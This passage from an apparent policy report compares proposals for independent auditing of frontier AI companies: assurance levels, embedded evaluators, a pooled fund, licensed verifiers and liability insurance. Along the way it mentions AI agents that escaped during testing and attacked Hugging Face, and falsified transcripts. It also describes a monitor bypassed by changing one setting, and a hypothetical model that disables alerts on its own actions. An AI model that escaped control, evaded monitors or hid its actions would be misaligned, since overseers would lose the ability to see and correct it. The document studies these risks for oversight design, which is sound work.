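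An investigation would have to deal with a dispute over whether the AI Act covers this kind of testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe a research exemption puts it outside the law. Their argument is reasonable, since the agents escaped during tests and not while customers were using a product. The Code does call for companies to manage risks throughout development, including before a model goes on the market, but it is a voluntary guide to the Act and can't extend it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could have strong powers over released models and little power over the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

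### Federal pressure on the state laws

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but a court could block any of the three, and Congress could replace them all with a national rule.

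Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if Illinois officials decide that the two are substantially equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because it is voluntary. New York's version of the clause applies only to incident reports.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Its full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation". The text dated July 22, 2026, leaves the bill number and committee blank. The bill was pending in early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

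## Proposed audit arrangements measured against the evidence

Most proposals for better AI audits borrow from industries with a longer history of inspection, such as accounting, banking and nuclear power. The table shows how five of these proposals would work.

| Proposal | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor sees | What becomes public | Who must act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
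| AI Assurance Levels | Usually the developer | The developer at lower levels, someone else at higher ones | From test access to one model up to the whole company | A summary or redacted report | The company; nobody outside it |
| Continuous embedded assessment | Developer and evaluator agree | Set by agreement | What comparable employees see | A detailed report every quarter | A named senior employee, then the board |
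| Compulsory pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through fees | What an approved plan requires | A standard public statement | The company must respond; regulators and courts decide on penalties |
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Whatever the law grants | Depends on the law | The government, if the law gives it the power |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | What the insurer demands before offering cover | Nothing, unless a law requires it | The insurer, by raising the price or refusing cover |

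### How deep an audit goes

"Audit" can mean a few weeks of testing or years of supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report include one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much the auditors checked for themselves and how much they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated the costs in the table.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors get | What they could find | What they could still miss |
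|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test access to several versions of a model, some internal information, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
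| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, constant monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

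The team recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2. However, AAL-2 also involves interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff, and OpenAI limits whom Apollo may talk to.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest. An audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 could have missed the internal research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Settings can also change after an audit, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and be downgraded if one of them changes materially. If a company refused access without good reason, auditors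 would count the refusal against it.

The main objection to audits is that they can create false confidence. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault, and a quick audit catches 40 of them without raising any false alarms. The other 960 models get clean reports, and 60 of those reports are wrong. A clean report then lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 6 percent, which is far from proof of safety. An audit that caught 80 of the faulty models would lower it to about 2 percent.

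Brundage and colleagues propose printing the level on the report, so that readers would know which kind of audit they are relying on. This would help an insurer or a regulator more than a member of the public who sees only the word "audited".

The scale rests mostly on analogy with financial auditing and arms control, and when the team wrote, AI assessments had been completed only at AAL-1. The Hugging Face investigation gives some direct evidence for the principle, since the investigators found the falsified transcripts only on their third visit. The levels would mainly narrow the transparency gap. They would improve independence most at AAL-3 and above, where someone other than the developer must pay. They do not require anyone to fix anything.

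### Evaluators who stay inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by a team mainly from the research organization GovAI, describes a stronger version of the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI began in autumn 2026. Evaluators would work at the company continuously, with the same access as its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. At a minimum, they would examine whether monitoring catches misbehavior by the AI agents that staff use, whether those agents can get past security controls, and whether models develop harmful tendencies during training or use. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to give the evaluators a specific reason.

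The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but could not remove findings because it disliked them, and the evaluators would say whether any cuts affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish a list of the recommendations it planned to adopt. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matured, evaluators would also take these problems to a government agency if the company's bodies failed to deal with them.

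Some direct evidence supports this design. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, the monitor covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass it. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The pilot and the later work at OpenAI show that embedded evaluators can find faults that matter, but not how many they would miss. The evidence also comes from two companies that had agreed to take part.

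Developers' strongest objection is that evaluators could leak secrets, including ones they overhear. The GovAI team suggests company-managed devices, logs of everything evaluators open, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. It notes that some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, evaluators might pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival. That comparison is persuasive for technical secrets, but it is untested because nobody has data on leaks by embedded AI evaluators.

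Legal exposure is harder to control. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order the same for an evaluator's notes. The GovAI team accepts that developers will largely have to bear this risk. It also notes that under a voluntary system, companies that invite evaluators take on legal risks that other companies avoid.

A legal requirement would remove that advantage. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, December 7, 2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend California's AI rules to more companies.

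Continuous assessment would greatly improve transparency, and the published follow-up would help with accountability. Continuous assessment would do less for independence as long as the company chose its evaluators and could end the arrangement. Evaluators who share an office with company staff for years may also grow sympathetic to them, so the GovAI team suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

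### Rules about who may evaluate

The AI Evaluator Forum bars ownership and other significant business ties between developers and embedded evaluators. Its general standard, AEF-1, requires that pay not depend on results and that evaluators be free to choose their methods. Kalkar and colleagues cite another rule from AEF-1, that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

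Some professions also limit the share of annual fees a firm can earn from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and earned the same from each would get about 17 percent of its income from every client. It would need other clients to meet either limit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

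Strict rules could also exclude people the field needs. Many experts hold shares from earlier jobs at private AI companies and can't easily sell them. Brundage and colleagues would bar these people from leading an audit of a company whose shares they own, but let them contribute if they disclosed their holdings.

The Forum's conditions would rule out the clearest conflicts of interest and help readers judge the rest. But an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still want the developer to hire it again. The conditions also don't require the company to act on what it learns.

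### A common fund

A fund that selected and paid evaluators would address the problem of repeat business. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a voluntary fund in July 2025. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, $10 million could buy up to ten AAL-2 audits.

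Voluntary funding leaves AI companies with some control. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta first put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta for further funding. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore legally require AI companies to pay, as American drug companies pay fees that fund government reviews of their products.

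Under the proposed design, evaluators would submit written plans, and a committee at the fund would choose among them. A company could challenge the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If evaluators still lacked the evidence they needed, they could report that as their finding, so a company could not pass by withholding documents. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

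The Gujarat experiment comes closest to testing this design, because it also combined central payment, outside assignment and repeat measurements. But the researchers assigned auditors at random. A committee that compares bids has more discretion, and evaluators may learn what its members prefer. Those members would need to be as independent of developers as the evaluators are.

A shortage of qualified people, which Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, could undermine the fund. If only two organizations can test a model's ability to design new weapons, it makes little difference whether the developer or the fund chooses between them. Many of the bodies that would certify evaluators, check their methods and manage the money also do not exist yet.

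In reply, they propose introducing the requirements gradually, spending part of the fund on training and new evaluators, and letting specialists from several organizations share an audit under one lead. Steady funding would probably attract more people, but the field might take years to grow, and developers release new models every few months.

The compulsory fund would increase independence more than the other four proposals. It would also improve accountability through the documented responses and retests that Kalkar and colleagues propose. The public would learn less than under the GovAI design, because it would receive only a standard statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limits. The full report would go to the company and the body that oversees evaluators.

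### Licensed private verifiers

Several laws and bills rely on government-licensed private verifiers. Usually, the government sets the safety outcomes, and verifiers compete to check whether developers achieve them. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to get an assessment every six months from a federally licensed verifier. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 for a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval could help a company defend itself in court. Accounts differ on whether California's SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers reports that it failed, while Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted in September 2026. The version they describe lets organizations earn a state designation but does not require developers to use a designated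 organization.

AI Frontiers raises the familiar objection that verifiers chosen and paid by developers may compete on leniency. By contrast, Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model laws of this kind, argues in its *Congressional Briefing* that the right marketplace would reward rigor and connect verifiers to customers who rely on trustworthy assessments.

That could work if customers hired the verifiers and could tell strict ones from lenient ones. A developer that mainly wants a license to operate or protection in court has less reason to care how strict its verifier is. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body inspect random samples of verifiers' work and withdraw approval from those that repeatedly fall short. Both sides argue from incentives and other industries, because licensed AI verification is too new to have a track record.

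*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared industry organization that would test models before release. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. A single tester would stop each company from choosing the evaluator most likely to favor it, but the tester might still depend on the industry as a whole.

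Licensing verifiers would narrow the accountability gap only where a law attached consequences to their reports. It would leave much of the independence gap in place as long as developers hire the verifiers.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by underestimating it. An insurer could demand tests, records and particular safeguards before offering cover, and charge riskier developers more. If developers could not operate without cover, an insurer's refusal would effectively ban them.

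The proposal depends on courts or legislators making developers pay for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the report of that name, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that never has to pay for harm has little to insure against. Liability has gained political support, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes the Trump administration's support for using it to enforce AI safety.

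However, insurers may be unable to price rare catastrophes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points to missing data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. A disaster that would cost $100 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, but only $10 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Ten years without such a disaster would barely help an insurer choose between these estimates, because the chance of that happening is about 99 percent in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second.

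Insurers' losses are also limited. With cover capped at $1 billion, an insurer would lose no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one, so it would have little extra reason to prevent the larger one.

Supporters have suggested several ways around these problems:

- **Better data and a government backstop.** CSIS, a think tank, wants a federal database of AI incidents and public cover for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb.
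- **Catastrophe bonds.** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* would have investors put up money that they lose if a defined disaster occurs. Developers would pay them regularly for taking that risk.
- **Compulsory public cover.** Trout (2024) proposes a government scheme that charges each developer according to its risk. Trout concedes that the financial argument fails for threats to human survival, because the government could not pay for those either.
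- **A mutual insurer.** Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes an insurer that would put frontier companies' own money at stake, enforce standards and organize peer reviews of incidents.

Dattani and Trout both work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger insurance market. An Institute for Law & AI blog post by an employee of the same company leaves open whether outside checks for insurers would build trust or become box-ticking.

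These proposals rest on an analogy with nuclear power and other insured industries. Insurance would make the inspector less dependent on pleasing the developer and give the developer a financial reason to fix faults. It would do little for transparency, because insurers have no general duty to publish what they learn about their clients.

### The same finding under three designs

In a hypothetical case, evaluators find that a model used only inside a company can switch off the alerts triggered by its own actions, and that it does so in 6 of 200 tests. Fixing the fault would mean pausing the model for two weeks, which would cost $100 million. The company's researchers argue that the tests were unrealistic.

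Embedded evaluators would be well placed to find this fault, and they would publish it in their next quarterly report. The senior employee responsible for safety would have to respond to it, and the evaluators could take the dispute to the board. If the board sided with the researchers, the evaluators could take it no further. The public would know about the risk, but the model would keep running unless a government agency had the power to stop it.

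The finding might never arise under the compulsory fund, because Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which uses of AI need verification, and lawmakers might leave out internal research. If they included it, a second panel of evaluators could settle the argument about the tests, and the unredacted report could go to a regulator. But Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as "evidence, not verdicts", so the case would stall if the regulator had no legal power to order a pause.

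An insurer might respond by raising the company's yearly premium from $20 million to $30 million. The company would then save money by paying the extra $10 million and leaving the fault alone. The insurer might not even raise the premium that much, because liability insurance covers harm to others, and the model has so far threatened only the company's own systems. Neither the company nor the insurer would need to tell anyone else about the fault.

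The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes a way past all three obstacles. Government examiners would test models and inspect companies from the outset, checking whether each developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The finding could still go unaddressed if the examiners missed it or officials chose not to act. Politicians have already redirected the work of the American and British testing institutes, and a larger inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.
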